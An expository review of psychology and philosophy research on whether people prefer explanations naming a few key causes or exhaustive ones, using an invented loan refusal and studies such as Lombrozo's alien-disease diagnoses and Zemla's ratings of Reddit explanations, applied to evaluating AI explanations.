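# Do people prefer explanations that name the key causes, or explanations that give every detail? Evidence and its use in evaluating AI explanations

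## What is being compared, and how preference is measured

An explanation of a decision gives someone information about what caused it. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied how people explain events to one another. Designers of AI systems now draw on that work because people often cannot see why a program decided as it did. These designers have to decide how much information each explanation should include.

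A causal factor is something that contributed to an outcome and could have changed it had the factor been different. A key-factor explanation names only the few causal factors that someone judges most important. An exhaustive explanation lists every factor or reasoning step that contributed. People may prefer one kind of explanation but understand the system better with the other, so preference and understanding need separate tests.

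### One refused loan

In an invented example, a bank's scoring program starts every loan application at 700 points, subtracts points for each of twelve inputs, and approves any application that keeps 600 or more. Dana ends with 580, so the bank refuses her. She loses 40 points for two missed card payments, 35 because her existing repayments take up 45 percent of her income, 12 for three recent credit applications, 10 because she only started her job last spring, and a total of 23 for eight smaller factors, such as the age of her oldest account.

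The bank could explain this in several ways:

- It could print all twelve inputs with the points that each one cost. That is an exhaustive explanation, at least of the program's arithmetic.
- It could write that she missed two card payments and that her repayments are too high for her income. That is a key-factor explanation, and roughly what credit law in the United States asks of lenders.
- It could set her application beside Omar's, which it approved. Omar has the same income, the same repayments and a job just as new, but he has missed no payments. That is a contrastive explanation, an answer to "why this rather than that?", limited to what makes the difference between the two. The "that" in the question, here an approval like Omar's, is the foil.

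All of these are true, so they are equal in soundness, which is how truthfully an explanation describes the parts it covers. They differ in completeness, which is how fully an explanation covers what produced the outcome. An explanation that names only the two key factors covers 75 of Dana's 120 lost points. An explanation can also be complete but unsound, for example if it lists all twelve inputs with the wrong points against them.

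Dana's causal factors are not equally decisive. She would reach 620 without the missed payments or 615 without the heavy repayments, and either change alone would get her the loan. An older job would bring her only to 590, so it would get her the loan only if something else changed too, such as the recent credit applications. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reports a measure of this difference proposed by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern. A cause has responsibility 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. The missed payments score 1 and the new job scores 1/2. A bank could use this measure to decide which factors count as key, though it would still have to choose a cut-off.

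### Four kinds of added detail

The two-factor explanation could grow in four quite different ways, and a word count would not tell them apart.

- It could gain root causes. A root cause is a cause in an explanation that no other cause in it explains. If the bank adds that Dana applied for credit three times since June, the explanation has three root causes where it had two.
- It could gain steps between cause and effect. Dana's employer cut her hours, so she missed two payments, so her score fell. The number of root causes has not gone up here, because the cut in hours has taken the place of the missed payments.
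- It could gain concrete particulars: the payments were for 85 dollars each, on a store card, due on 4 March and 4 April. No new cause has come in.
- It could gain redundant or obvious statements, for instance that the bank prefers to lend to people who will pay it back.

Whether a statement is obvious depends on the reader, and an obvious statement can still name a real cause. Miller borrows an example from the psychologists Denis Hilton and Ben Slugoski about the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. The explosion needed both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere, but the seals seem a better explanation. Oxygen is present at every launch, and the explainer assumes that the listener knows this.

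A chain of causes has no natural end. Miller notes that the causes of a bouncing ball stopping go back to the Big Bang, yet most adults can explain to a child why it stops. Even a short story contains more causes than anyone would list. Hilton charted a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident and found over 20 events and 30 causes, all of them relevant. So Dana's list of twelve inputs fully covers the scoring program but little else. It leaves out why she missed the payments and why the bank deducts 40 points for them.

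If people in an experiment prefer the longer explanation, we can't tell whether they prefer more causes until we check what the longer version added. For example, Dana might welcome the dates of the missed payments, which she can check against her own records, but find the remark about the bank's lending policy insulting.

### The whole story, or the difference

Philosophers have defended two conflicting ideals of explanation. *Probability, Explanation, and Information* (Railton, 1981) presents the purest version of one of them, completeness. It describes an "ideal explanatory text" for every event. Where the event has causes, the text would give a law-based account of every node and link in the causal network leading to it, describe all the mechanisms, and derive the laws themselves from theory. If time had no beginning, the text would be infinitely long. Railton did not think anyone could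 write such a text. In his view, scientists aim to be able, in principle, to produce any part of it.

Railton wanted to use the ideal text as a standard for measuring explanations. A statement carries explanatory information to the extent that it helps someone who does not know the ideal text to answer questions about it. The statement that a Geiger counter is clicking because the rock beside it contains uranium gives one central feature of a very long text. A physics textbook's account of radioactive decay gives much more of the text, so it ranks higher on what Railton called a continuum of explanatoriness. By this standard, the list of twelve is better than the two-factor explanation, because anyone who has the list can answer every question that the short version answers, and more.

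Railton, though, wrote that even people who knew the whole text would fit what they told to the occasion, and "there would be no need to flaunt it", so he should not be counted among those who would tell Dana everything. He also warned against confusing an explanation's different merits. One explanation may be easier to apply than another, or to translate into modern Greek, without explaining any better.

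The rival ideal starts from how people ordinarily talk about causes. They say that clicking "send" caused an email to be sent, and hardly ever mention the flow of electricity to the laptop. Philosophers call this causal selection. It is puzzling under the "egalitarian" concept of causation, which *Causal selection and egalitarianism* (Bebb and Beebee) describes as common among metaphysicians. If causes are whatever an effect depends on, the electricity caused the sending just as much as the click did. According to *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy* (Franklin-Hall, 2015), most philosophers have followed John Stuart Mill in thinking that only a pragmatic account of causal selection is possible. Franklin-Hall disagrees, and looks for a principle in the trade-off between how abstract an explanation is and how stable it is.

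Germund Hesslow, Hilton and the philosopher Peter Lipton proposed that the choice of which causes to cite depends on the question being answered. Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. A peasant there may explain it by the drought, and an official of the World Health Organization by the government's failure to stock reserves of food. Both are right, because they are comparing the famine with different foils. The drought explains why famine came this year and not in other years, while the lack of reserves may explain why it came to India and not to other countries. Lipton's rule is to cite a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. In Dana's case, the comparison with Omar leaves only the missed payments. Suppose that Lucy also got a loan, with two missed payments like Dana's but hardly any debt. Dana's heavy repayments would then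 explain why her result differed from Lucy's, since both had missed two payments.

The rule works well for excluding causes but is much less help in deciding how many to keep. Lipton wrote that in real life there is seldom only one causal difference between the fact and the foil, and that his model still needed a way to handle several. A real approved applicant, for example, would differ from Dana in six or seven of the twelve inputs. Hesslow's version, as Miller reports it, assigns the greatest explanatory power to the explanation that highlights the most differences, which favours a longer answer. And if Dana asks only why the bank refused her rather than not refusing her, without comparing herself to a particular applicant, Lipton held that a proper answer has to give all the causes.

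The two ideals therefore conflict less than they seem to. Railton describes what there is to tell, and the selection theorists describe what is needed to answer a particular question. Woodward points out in *What Explains Causal Selection?* that judgements singling out one cause are only one kind of causal judgement. This matters for experiments because someone who picks the missed payments as "the" cause has not denied that the debts were also a cause, and could consistently rate the longer explanation as more accurate.

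### What Miller's review claims

Miller's review, published as a journal article in 2019, brought the selection view to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable. Miller, a computer scientist, surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation. He complained that people who build explanation tools mostly follow their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He highlighted four findings, two of which concern how much an explanation should include.

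One is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why an event P happened instead of some Q, even when they leave Q unsaid. The other is that people select their explanations in a "biased" way. He writes that hardly anyone expects to hear the complete cause of an event, and that people are adept at picking one or two causes out of a sometimes infinite number.

These claims are about what people ask for, what they expect, and what they do when they explain. They do not show that people who receive a complete explanation dislike it or learn less from it. Some of the evidence concerns only explainers. In an experiment by Seth Chin-Parker and Julie Cantelon, some participants described robots and others explained why the robots belonged to a category. The describers mentioned more features, while the explainers focused on features that distinguish one category from another. This supports Miller's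 account of how people build explanations, but none of the participants were given explanations to respond to.

At one point in the review, Miller goes further and says research indicates that people request only contrastive explanations and that complete ones are too great a cognitive burden. This claim is stronger than the material around it. Miller also reports that Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber reject the idea that every plain "why?" has an implied foil. They argue that people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them, and plain ones when they are curious about how a fact fits into the world. On their account, a plain question calls for an unbroken causal chain. Miller also considers the objection that the causal chains inside an AI model may be shorter and easier to understand than those behind real-world events. He replies with a testable hypothesis. People seem "cognitively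 wired" for contrasts, he writes, so "one can argue" that laypeople will find contrastive explanations more intuitive and more valuable.

The selection of causes is also "biased" in the sense that which factors count as "key" depends partly on who is choosing. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people the story of a Mr Jones, killed on his way home when a teenager on drugs drove a truck into his car, and asked them to complete an "if only" sentence that would undo the accident. Participants who took the part of Mr Jones's family tended to undo his unusual choices, such as a detour along the beach. Those who took the part of the driver's family more often undid something the driver had done. Similarly, a bank and an applicant it refused may choose different factors to explain the refusal.

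### Liking an explanation and being able to use it

A preference measure is a rating, ranking or choice that records how much people like an explanation. Researchers typically ask people to rate how satisfying or good it is, on a scale from one to about seven. Some use a ready-made questionnaire called the explanation satisfaction scale. A performance measure tests what people can do with the explanation. A researcher might give Dana ten new applications and ask which ones the program will refuse, or include a faulty decision to see whether she notices it. Researchers use such tests to learn about her mental model, which is her picture of how the system reaches its results.

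Small changes in what people are asked to rate can reverse which explanation they favor. Miller describes studies of explanations for why "Fred went to the restaurant". John Leddo and colleagues found that people rated "Fred was hungry and had money in his pocket" as more likely than "Fred was hungry" alone, although two things together can never be more probable than one of them. John McClure and Hilton found the same tendency. Yet when people judged which explanation was best, they preferred hunger alone, unless the other condition was unlikely.

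Ratings of understanding are also accurate only if people know how well they understand something, and often they do not. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, from one to seven, how well they understood devices such as helicopters, zippers and cylinder locks. The first ratings were towards the upper end of the scale. They fell after people tried to write out, step by step, how a device works, and fell again after a diagnostic question such as how to pick the lock. Psychologists call this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. Because of it, an explanation can be rated highly just for making readers feel informed.

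In a 2023 experiment by Greta Warren and colleagues, ratings of explanations and tests of how well people could predict an AI system gave different results. The system predicted whether a person had drunk too much to drive. Some participants read counterfactual explanations, which described how the result would have differed ("John would have been under the limit if he had drunk fewer units"). Others read causal explanations, such as that John was over the limit because he drank many units. Participants rated the counterfactual explanations higher for satisfaction and trust, but both kinds improved their predictions of the system by the same amount.

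Satisfaction can be the explainer's aim rather than the reader's. Miller notes that when a system's explanation is meant to win trust, a less likely but more convincing account might work better than the true cause. A bank that wants fewer complaints has some reason to choose the letters that readers rate highest. Preference still matters, since people can stop reading an explanation they dislike, but measuring it is no substitute for testing understanding.

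Ratings can also depend on whether people see one explanation or both. If Dana sees only the two-factor explanation, she cannot tell that ten inputs are missing, and she judges whether it makes sense of her refusal. If she also sees the full list, she will notice the omissions and may mark the short version down as evasive. The comparison could equally hurt the list, which looks thorough on its own but can seem to bury the answer when shown next to two clear sentences. Refused applicants normally get one letter, so ratings from people who saw one explanation come closer to their situation.

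Side-by-side designs can also exaggerate a small preference. If every participant likes the short version only slightly better, average ratings will hardly differ, yet 100 percent will pick it in a forced choice. Showing each person only one explanation avoids this, but people use rating scales differently, so it takes many more participants to detect a real difference.

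## Diagnosing invented diseases: when people choose fewer causes

Much of the evidence that people prefer explanations with few causes comes from made-up medical cases. *Explanatory coherence in social explanations* (1993), by Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall, includes an early one about a woman called Cheryl, who feels tired, has gained weight and has an upset stomach. Pregnancy could explain all three symptoms, but so could a combination of mononucleosis, having stopped exercising and a virus. Participants rated pregnancy as both the better and the more probable explanation.

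Three separate causes rarely occur together, so participants may have chosen pregnancy because it was more probable. Their choice therefore does not show that people value simplicity. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, pointed out that in every story, multiplying the participants' own probabilities for the three separate causes gave a lower figure than their probability for the single cause. She ran four experiments to separate the effects of simplicity and probability.

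### One disease or two

Lombrozo asked students to play a doctor on the planet Zorg. Their patient, an alien called Treda, had sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease always causes sore minttels but never spots, and a Humel infection always causes spots but never sore minttels. Nothing else causes either symptom. The students picked the "most satisfying" explanation from six options: each disease alone or any two together.

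The first experiment had 48 participants. Among those who learned nothing about how common the diseases were, 96 percent chose Tritchet's syndrome. Only 17 percent of them gave simplicity as their reason, while 39 percent said one disease was enough to explain the symptoms and 39 percent said one disease was more probable than two. This last answer is sensible if the three diseases are about equally common and each affects less than half the population.

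Choosing the single disease stops being sensible when that disease is rare enough. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 has it, while 1 in 20 has each of the other two, independently of one another. Then 1 person in 400 (1/20 × 1/20) has both of the other two. In a town of 20,000 people, 20 have the single disease and 50 have the pair. Since the diseases always cause their symptoms, the pair is 2.5 times as likely to be the right diagnosis.

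In the second experiment, Lombrozo told 144 new participants how many of Zorg's 750 aliens had each disease. The single disease always affected 50. The other two became more common from one group of participants to the next, and participants had to work out how many aliens would have both. In a third experiment, 108 participants saw no written figures and instead watched slides of aliens testing positive or negative for each disease, in the same proportions. The table gives results for five of the eight versions. Its last column gives the share of participants who would choose the single disease if choices were split in proportion to the odds.

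| Aliens with the single disease | Aliens expected to have both others | Chose single disease (written figures) | Chose single disease (slides) | Split matching the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 94% | 96% | 94% |
| 50 | 56 | 89% | 59% | 47% |
| 50 | 73 | 61% | not run | 41% |
| 50 | 100 | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| 50 | 504 | 39% | 41% | 9% |

About two in five participants chose the single disease even when the pair was ten times as likely, whereas someone who always picked the likelier diagnosis would never choose it in any row after the first. Each percentage for the written figures comes from only 18 people, so small differences mean little (61 and 67 percent are 11 people and 12), but the overall pattern is clear. Participants responded to the numbers, but as a group they behaved as if the single disease had started out about four times as probable as the pair. A preference that strong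 would still favor the single disease by 4 to 2.5 in the 1-in-400 example, and roughly 62 percent of people would choose it.

The choice also affected what people remembered. In the slide experiment, just under 7 percent of the aliens had the single disease. When the pair was twice as likely, participants who had chosen the pair estimated this figure at 8 percent on average, while those who had chosen the single disease estimated 19 percent.

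Telling participants how many aliens would have both diseases removed most of the preference for the single disease. In the fourth experiment, participants saw the version in which 73 aliens would have both, and Lombrozo told half of them this figure. Only 17 percent of that half chose the single disease, compared with 61 percent before. The other half were not given the figure, but were asked to choose the "most likely" explanation instead of the most satisfying one. Of these, 46 percent chose the single disease, which was not reliably different from 61 percent. Inability to do the arithmetic cannot explain much of the preference. In the second experiment, 69 percent of participants correctly solved a separate problem that required them to multiply probabilities, but they were not significantly more likely than the rest to choose the pair. Many participants who could do the calculation apparently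 did not think to do it for Treda.

### Which causes count

In these experiments the single disease had both fewer causes and fewer root causes, so the results cannot show which of the two people count. In 2017, Pacer and Lombrozo, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, separated them with a new set of facts about Zorg. Tritchet's and Morad's diseases now cause the two symptoms only when an alien has both. An alien can develop each one independently, or can catch Hummel's disease, which causes both. Participants chose between two main explanations:

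- Treda has Hummel's disease, which caused Tritchet's and Morad's. This names three causes, but only one of them is a root cause.
- Treda does not have Hummel's disease, and developed Tritchet's and Morad's independently. This names two causes, both of them roots.

The first explanation was chosen by 83 percent of people, although a preference for as few causes as possible would have led them to the second. Another group learned of a simple chain in which Hummel's disease can cause Tritchet's, which causes the symptoms. Both explanations then have one root cause, and 44 percent chose the longer one, close to an even split. The two groups together had only 36 people because almost half of those recruited failed comprehension checks on the story.

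A larger experiment, with 291 people, addressed the possibility that participants had simply guessed that the two diseases rarely occur together by chance. Pacer and Lombrozo showed them 120 aliens and which diseases each one had. Even when the two diseases had arisen without Hummel's two or three times as often as with it, participants chose the single-root explanation more often than the frequencies warranted. In the chain version, choices followed the frequencies. In a further experiment, the preference was stronger when Hummel's disease led to the other two more reliably. Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that people value a strong root cause because knowing about it lets them predict its effects and prevent all of them by treating one disease.

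By this count, the cut in Dana's hours would add no complexity to the bank's explanation, while her recent credit applications would. But the two-disease option on Zorg contradicted the three-disease one, because it stated that Treda did not have Hummel's disease instead of just leaving the disease out.

### Simplicity against fit

Real causes often fail to produce their effects, and then the explanation with the fewest causes may not fit the evidence well. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, start from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities in light of evidence. For two rival explanations it gives:

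odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. Suppose an airplane crashes, either because its landing system failed or because its wings and engine both failed. If each failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the odds initially favor the landing system by 1,000 to 1. Then we learn that black smoke came out of the engine before the crash. If a landing system failure would produce a crash with smoke only once in 10,000 times, and the double failure would always produce one, the odds become 1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 to 10. The explanation with two causes is now ten times as likely as the explanation with one.

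According to Johnson and colleagues, people rarely know such figures and instead use the number of causes to estimate both parts of the calculation. They take few causes as a sign of a high prior probability (the probability before any evidence comes in) and many causes as a sign of a good fit to the evidence. In the first study, some participants judged whether an elf picked at random was more likely to have one particular disease or two others. Their answers averaged −2.19 on a scale from −5 (the single disease) to 5 (the pair). Others judged whether an elf with the single disease or an elf with the pair was more likely to develop both symptoms. Their answers averaged 1.41, favoring the pair.

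If the account is right, the preference for one cause should weaken when causes do not always produce their effects, because fit then becomes uncertain. The preference did weaken, but only somewhat. When the diseases always produced their symptoms, 66 participants averaged −3.81 on the same kind of scale. The average was −3.00 when each disease in the pair produced its symptom 90 percent of the time and the single disease produced both symptoms 80 percent of the time. These rates keep the fit about equal, since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The preference also varied with subject matter, and was strongest for physical systems, such as patterns in ultraviolet waves, and weakest for social ones, such as teamwork in a volleyball team. Even for social systems with unreliable causes, participants leaned towards one cause, at −1.22.

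### Does simplicity have a role of its own?

Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, tested whether the preference remains after adjusting for these two estimates. In their study, 233 people rated both explanations of an alien's symptoms from 0 to 100, some rating how probable they were and others how satisfying. The participants also estimated each explanation's prior probability and fit. After adjusting for those estimates, the one-disease explanation still scored about 28 points higher on both kinds of rating. When a second group of 233 read figures for prior probability and fit in the text, the gap in probability ratings fell to 13 points. The gap in satisfaction ratings was 24 points, not reliably smaller than before. So people seem to find the simpler explanation more satisfying not only because they find it more probable.

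Contrary to Johnson and colleagues' finding, participants thought the single disease fit the evidence better than the pair did, by 81 to 66. In a follow-up, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo reproduced both patterns and traced the difference partly to wording. The two sets of stories gave different impressions of how likely the symptoms were to appear together. The idea that more causes suggest a better fit is therefore less well supported than the preference for one cause.

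*Inside Ockham's Razor*, a later paper by Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, looks at how people treat the causes that an explanation leaves out. For example, an antique clock runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs would cause both problems, while worn gears would cause only the first and a winding malfunction only the second. Suppose each fault is present in 80 percent of such clocks. Someone who considers only the faults each explanation names will compare 80 percent for the spring-plugs with 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8) for the other two faults together, and choose the spring-plugs. But if each explanation also means that the faults it leaves out are absent, the probability is 3.2 percent (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2) for the spring-plugs alone and 12.8 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2) for the other two faults without the spring-plugs. The explanation with two faults is then four times as likely.

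Across three studies with 982 people, participants tended to reason in the first way even though the explanations stated which causes were absent. The error shrank when the effect required a cause to be absent, or when the story described the absence as having effects of its own. People may therefore prefer explanations with fewer causes partly because they give too little weight to what an explanation says did not happen.

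The most serious challenge comes from a preprint, *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations*, which reports that arithmetic errors biased people's estimates of prior probability towards the explanation with more causes. Judging by the 2022 averages, participants in that study may have made the same mistake. They gave the single disease a prior probability of 33 percent and the pair 23 percent, but if all three diseases were equally common and independent, the pair should have got about 11 percent. In the preprint, a bias towards fewer causes sometimes appeared when people judged probability in light of the evidence. It disappeared when the explanation with more causes was worded to be easier to take in, and also after people had seen several similar stories, even though the number of causes stayed the same. On this view, people were responding to how easy an explanation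 was to process.

Lombrozo's fourth experiment fits that reading well, since a single sentence about how many aliens had both diseases cut the preference from 61 to 17 percent. The reading is harder to reconcile with the 83 percent who chose the explanation with three diseases, which was surely no easier to take in. If the preprint's results hold up, they undermine the claim that people dislike extra causes as such, but not the observation that people often choose one disease when two are more likely.

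The preference for fewer causes depends on how the causes and effects are arranged. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, with 544 adults, found the strongest preference in the arrangement used for Treda, where one or two causes explain two separate effects. The preference was modest when people chose between one cause and two that jointly produce a single effect, and it reversed in a third arrangement. A refused loan is a single effect with several contributing causes, so it resembles the arrangement with the modest preference more than it resembles Treda's case. For everyday events, people often give higher ratings to explanations with more mechanisms.

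### Choosing a diagnosis and wanting detail

Treda's doctors had to decide what was wrong with her. Participants who chose Tritchet's syndrome thought that she probably did not have Morad's disease, or at least saw no reason to suppose that she did, so they were not choosing to leave out a known cause. A key-factor explanation of Dana's result would leave out factors that did contribute, because the bank's program has recorded all twelve deductions and none of them is in doubt.

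Three of the six explanations named just one disease, but two of those left a symptom unexplained. Hardly anyone picked those two, and the few who did gave reasons showing that they had meant something else. So participants preferred fewer causes only among explanations that covered all the symptoms. The two-factor letter to Dana does not meet that standard, since it leaves some of her lost points unexplained. Participants also avoided adding Morad's disease to Tritchet's syndrome, which already explained all the symptoms. That gives some support to cutting redundant material, but it is weak evidence for cutting facts that are known but minor, because the extra disease was also an unsupported guess.

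In a direct test, researchers would tell participants that laboratory results had confirmed both Morad's disease and a Humel infection, then ask whether the doctor should mention one or both. None of these experiments did that, and few people would probably want the doctor to leave one out.

The experiments are more informative about readers who must judge whether an explanation is true. If Dana could not see the program's records and had to choose between a false account with one cause and a true account with two, these results suggest that the false one would have an advantage, especially if nobody told her how often the two causes occur together. In Pacer and Lombrozo's third experiment, some participants chose an explanation before they reported how often they had seen each combination of diseases, and others reported first. When the evidence did not favor the single-root explanation,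 people who had already chosen it distorted their reports further in its favor. If Dana accepted the false account, she might later remember the evidence for it as stronger than it was.

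## Rating everyday explanations: when people choose more causes

The people who diagnosed Treda had to work out which diseases she had. Readers of everyday explanations usually only judge how good an explanation is, because someone else has already named the causes. In 2017 Jeffrey Zemla, Steven Sloman, Christos Bechlivanidis and David Lagnado published two experiments on how people make this judgment. Participants gave higher ratings to explanations with more causes.

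### Explanations from Reddit

Zemla and colleagues took eight questions from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for plain answers. The questions covered history, public health, law and social policy. One asked why college tuition has gone up, and another why doctors sometimes catch Ebola from their patients despite their training. The researchers picked three answers to each question, for a total of 24 explanations. Each of 235 people read one explanation, rated on a seven-point scale whether it was a good explanation, and rated it on 20 other qualities, such as how complex it was and whether it had gaps.

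The researchers also drew a diagram of the causes and effects in each explanation and counted the root causes. Explanations with more root causes got higher ratings (a correlation of .64, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Longer explanations also got higher ratings (.60), and explanations that seemed to have gaps got lower ones (−.65). The average number of steps between a root cause and the outcome was almost unrelated to the ratings (.08). In the Zorg experiments, people also did not mind extra steps, but they avoided extra root causes.

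These correlations are less solid than one might expect from a study with 235 participants, because they compare only 24 explanations, each with an average rating from about ten readers. The researchers also had to use their own judgment in drawing the diagrams, and the explanations differed in many ways at once. Readers gave much better ratings to explanations they found well written (a correlation of .79), and these tended to be longer. After the researchers adjusted for quality of writing, length no longer reliably predicted the ratings, and the correlation for root causes fell to .43, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Perhaps people who write well also tend to know more causes, which could produce the correlation even if readers didn't care how many causes an explanation named.

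### Joining two explanations

The second experiment dealt with this problem by changing the number of causes directly. For each of six questions, Zemla and colleagues prepared two explanations, A and B, which gave entirely different causes but were similar in length, detail and number of causes. A third version joined the two. One question was why China's population was not falling after 35 years of the one-child policy. Explanation A was that ethnic minorities and rural families were exempt. Explanation B was that people were living longer and that wealthier couples could pay the fines. The joined version gave all four reasons.

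Ninety people each read one version for every question. For all six questions, the joined version got higher ratings than the two single versions on average. Seventy-five of the 90 people gave higher average ratings to the joined explanations they read than to the single ones. If the version had made no difference, about 45 would have done so.

The joined version used the same sentences as A and B, so its advantage can't come from a better or more expert writer. The researchers also assigned the explanations, so readers who liked long answers could not choose them. But joining two explanations roughly doubles the length, and readers rated the joined versions as more detailed as well as richer in causes. The study did not include a version of A made equally long by adding detail about the same causes, so we don't know how much of the advantage came from the number of causes.

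The joined version could also have won because readers disagreed about which single version was convincing. If half of readers find A convincing and the other half find B convincing, each single version will get mixed ratings, while the joined version will give everyone something they like, even if nobody values having more causes. Comparing the joined version with the more popular of A and B is therefore a harder test. The joined version never did worse than the more popular one, but it was reliably ahead for only three of the six questions.

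Zemla and colleagues also looked for a point at which an explanation has too many causes. Before reading the explanations, participants rated how many reasons a good answer should have, on a scale from one (a single reason) to seven (many). The averages for the six questions ran from 3.8 to 5.7. Most of the joined versions went beyond what participants had asked for and still got high ratings. However, the joined explanation about China gave only four reasons, so this is weak evidence about how people would respond to the full list of twelve inputs behind Dana's refusal.

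### Why extra causes might help

Zemla and colleagues suggest that people want an explanation to account fully for the outcome, and that extra causes help by making the outcome seem inevitable. Suppose, using invented figures, that the exemptions alone would have had a 60 percent chance of keeping China's population growing, and longer lives alone a 50 percent chance. If the two causes work independently, the chance that neither keeps it growing is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent. Together they make growth 80 percent likely, so someone who hears both has less reason to wonder why the population didn't fall.

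This could explain why Lombrozo's participants preferred one disease. That disease always caused both symptoms, so adding a second could not make the symptoms any more certain. *The Progress of Understanding Explanations*, published by the Psychonomic Society, describes the difference between causes that always work and causes that only sometimes work as an intriguing possible explanation for the conflict.

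The tasks also differed in what people had to judge. On Zorg, each extra disease made the diagnosis less likely to be true. Readers of the explanations about China seem to have taken the stated causes as given. If they had been judging how likely the whole explanation was to be true, they should have rated the joined version lower.

People who take causes as given can favor explanations that include false ones. One of the reasons offered for China's growing population was a decline in the death rate, but according to World Bank figures that Zemla and colleagues cite, the death rate had risen slightly since the policy began. The joined version that included this false reason still got higher ratings than the single versions, so a high rating is poor evidence that an explanation is sound. We can't tell how much the false reason contributed to the ratings, because joining also added other reasons.

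The idea about inevitability implies that people should stop preferring extra causes once the competing explanations make the outcome equally likely. The 2017 experiments did not test this, but the study of 544 adults described earlier gives it some support. In that study, people favored two causes over one when either cause alone would have been enough to produce the effect. The preference sometimes reversed when the researchers stated how common the causes were and how reliably they worked, and matched these figures across explanations.

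People may simply have learned that some kinds of event usually have several causes. *Is simplicity always desirable in an explanation?*, also from the Psychonomic Society, raises this possibility as an objection to the idea about inevitability. The possibility fits participants' requests for several reasons before they had read any explanation. It also fits the finding by Johnson and colleagues that the preference for one cause is weakest for social systems, since most of the questions from Reddit were about society. But even for social systems, Johnson's participants did not prefer several causes, so the subject matter can't be the whole reason Zemla's participants did.

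In later work, the same four researchers ran five experiments and found that people were less inclined to favor explanations with few causes when the explanations described how the causes work (Zemla, Sloman and colleagues, 2023, *Not so simple! Causal mechanisms increase preference for complex explanations*). They suggest that people often judge bare lists of causes by how likely they are to be correct. When an explanation describes these mechanisms, people can also judge how well they understand the connection between cause and effect, and an explanation with more causes has more connections to describe.

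People may want an explanation to name enough causes to produce the outcome, even when comparing two cases. *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations* reports that people preferred crediting an effect to several factors that were together enough to produce it over crediting only the factor that differed between the cases. This finding fits poorly with Lipton's rule, which picks out that one factor.

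This is also a problem for the two-factor letter. The two factors it names would leave Dana with 625 points, above the cut-off of 600. Even her four largest deductions total only 97 points and would leave her at 603, so an explanation would need at least five factors to guarantee a refusal. If people like explanations that make the outcome inevitable, Dana should prefer five factors to two. But she would have no such reason to prefer twelve to a smaller set that already guaranteed the refusal.

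### Exact figures and irrelevant facts

An explanation can also gain detail without gaining causes. Bechlivanidis, Lagnado and colleagues, in *Concreteness and Abstraction in Everyday Explanation*, tested whether people like this kind of detail. In one experiment, 61 people read a made-up newspaper report about a landslide and rated three explanations of it:

- The concrete version gave exact figures. The hill had a slope of 37 degrees, vegetation covered 13 percent of it, and its grains of sand were 2/64 of an inch across.
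- The abstract version said that the slope was steep, the vegetation sparse and the sand fine.
- The irrelevant version kept the exact figures and added that the sand was light brown, that the vegetation was not edible and that the hill was five miles north of the site of a lilac festival.

All three versions gave the same three causes. The abstract one got the lowest ratings, about half a standard deviation below the concrete one. The irrelevant version did about as well as the concrete version, although the same participants said afterwards that facts such as the color of the sand had little to do with the landslide. Another 61 people gave the same pattern of ratings for explanations of a poor strawberry harvest. Adding ranges to the abstract version, such as "low temperature (0–5 degrees Celsius)", did not raise its ratings, so people were not just impressed by seeing numbers.

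The researchers then used short stories about everyday events, twelve in each experiment, and changed one detail at a time. For example, one explanation of a road accident was that Michael had drunk eight vodka shots and three gin and tonics, while another was that he had drunk an excessive amount of alcohol. Another version included the irrelevant detail that he had the drinks at Joe's bar. Participants rated each explanation on a slider from poor to excellent.

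| Comparison | People | Average for concrete version | Average for other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact details or a general description | 60 | 77.1 | 67.3 (general) |
| Without or with an irrelevant fact | 61 | 76.2 | 69.7 (with) |
| Without or with an irrelevant fact, new stories | 44 | 74.7 | 73.7 (with) |
| Unfamiliar exact details or a general description | 36 | 68.2 | 82.5 (general) |

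The last row shows when exact detail stops helping. In one of its stories, about a warehouse fire, the concrete explanation gave the cause as ethyl chloride and the abstract one gave it as a highly flammable material. The concrete explanation doesn't help readers understand why there was a fire unless they know that ethyl chloride burns easily. People preferred the abstract explanation in 11 of the row's 12 stories. The bank's letter could fail in the same way if it told Dana that her repayments were 45 percent of her income without saying that this was high.

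Irrelevant facts lowered ratings in one set of stories but made no reliable difference in the other set or in the landslide and strawberry experiments. People therefore seem fairly tolerant of irrelevant facts, at least in small amounts. However, participants saw the competing versions side by side, which may have exaggerated the preference for exact details.

These results also weaken the evidence from the joined explanations. If people rate explanations with exact detail higher even when the causes stay the same, detail could well explain some of the joined versions' advantage.

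Bechlivanidis and colleagues suggest that people like concrete detail because they tend to focus on the particular past event. An insurance agent handling a claim wants to know exactly what happened, while a policy maker trying to prevent accidents needs an explanation that applies to other cases. Dana could have either aim, but to plan her next application she mainly needs to know that missed payments count heavily.

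### Matching the explanation to the event

The Reddit questions were more complicated than Treda's two symptoms, which could explain why people wanted more causes. Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, proposed that people like an explanation to be about as complex as the event. They asked a new group to rate the complexity of the questions from Zemla's second experiment. Zemla's participants had wanted more complex answers to the questions that this group rated as more complex.

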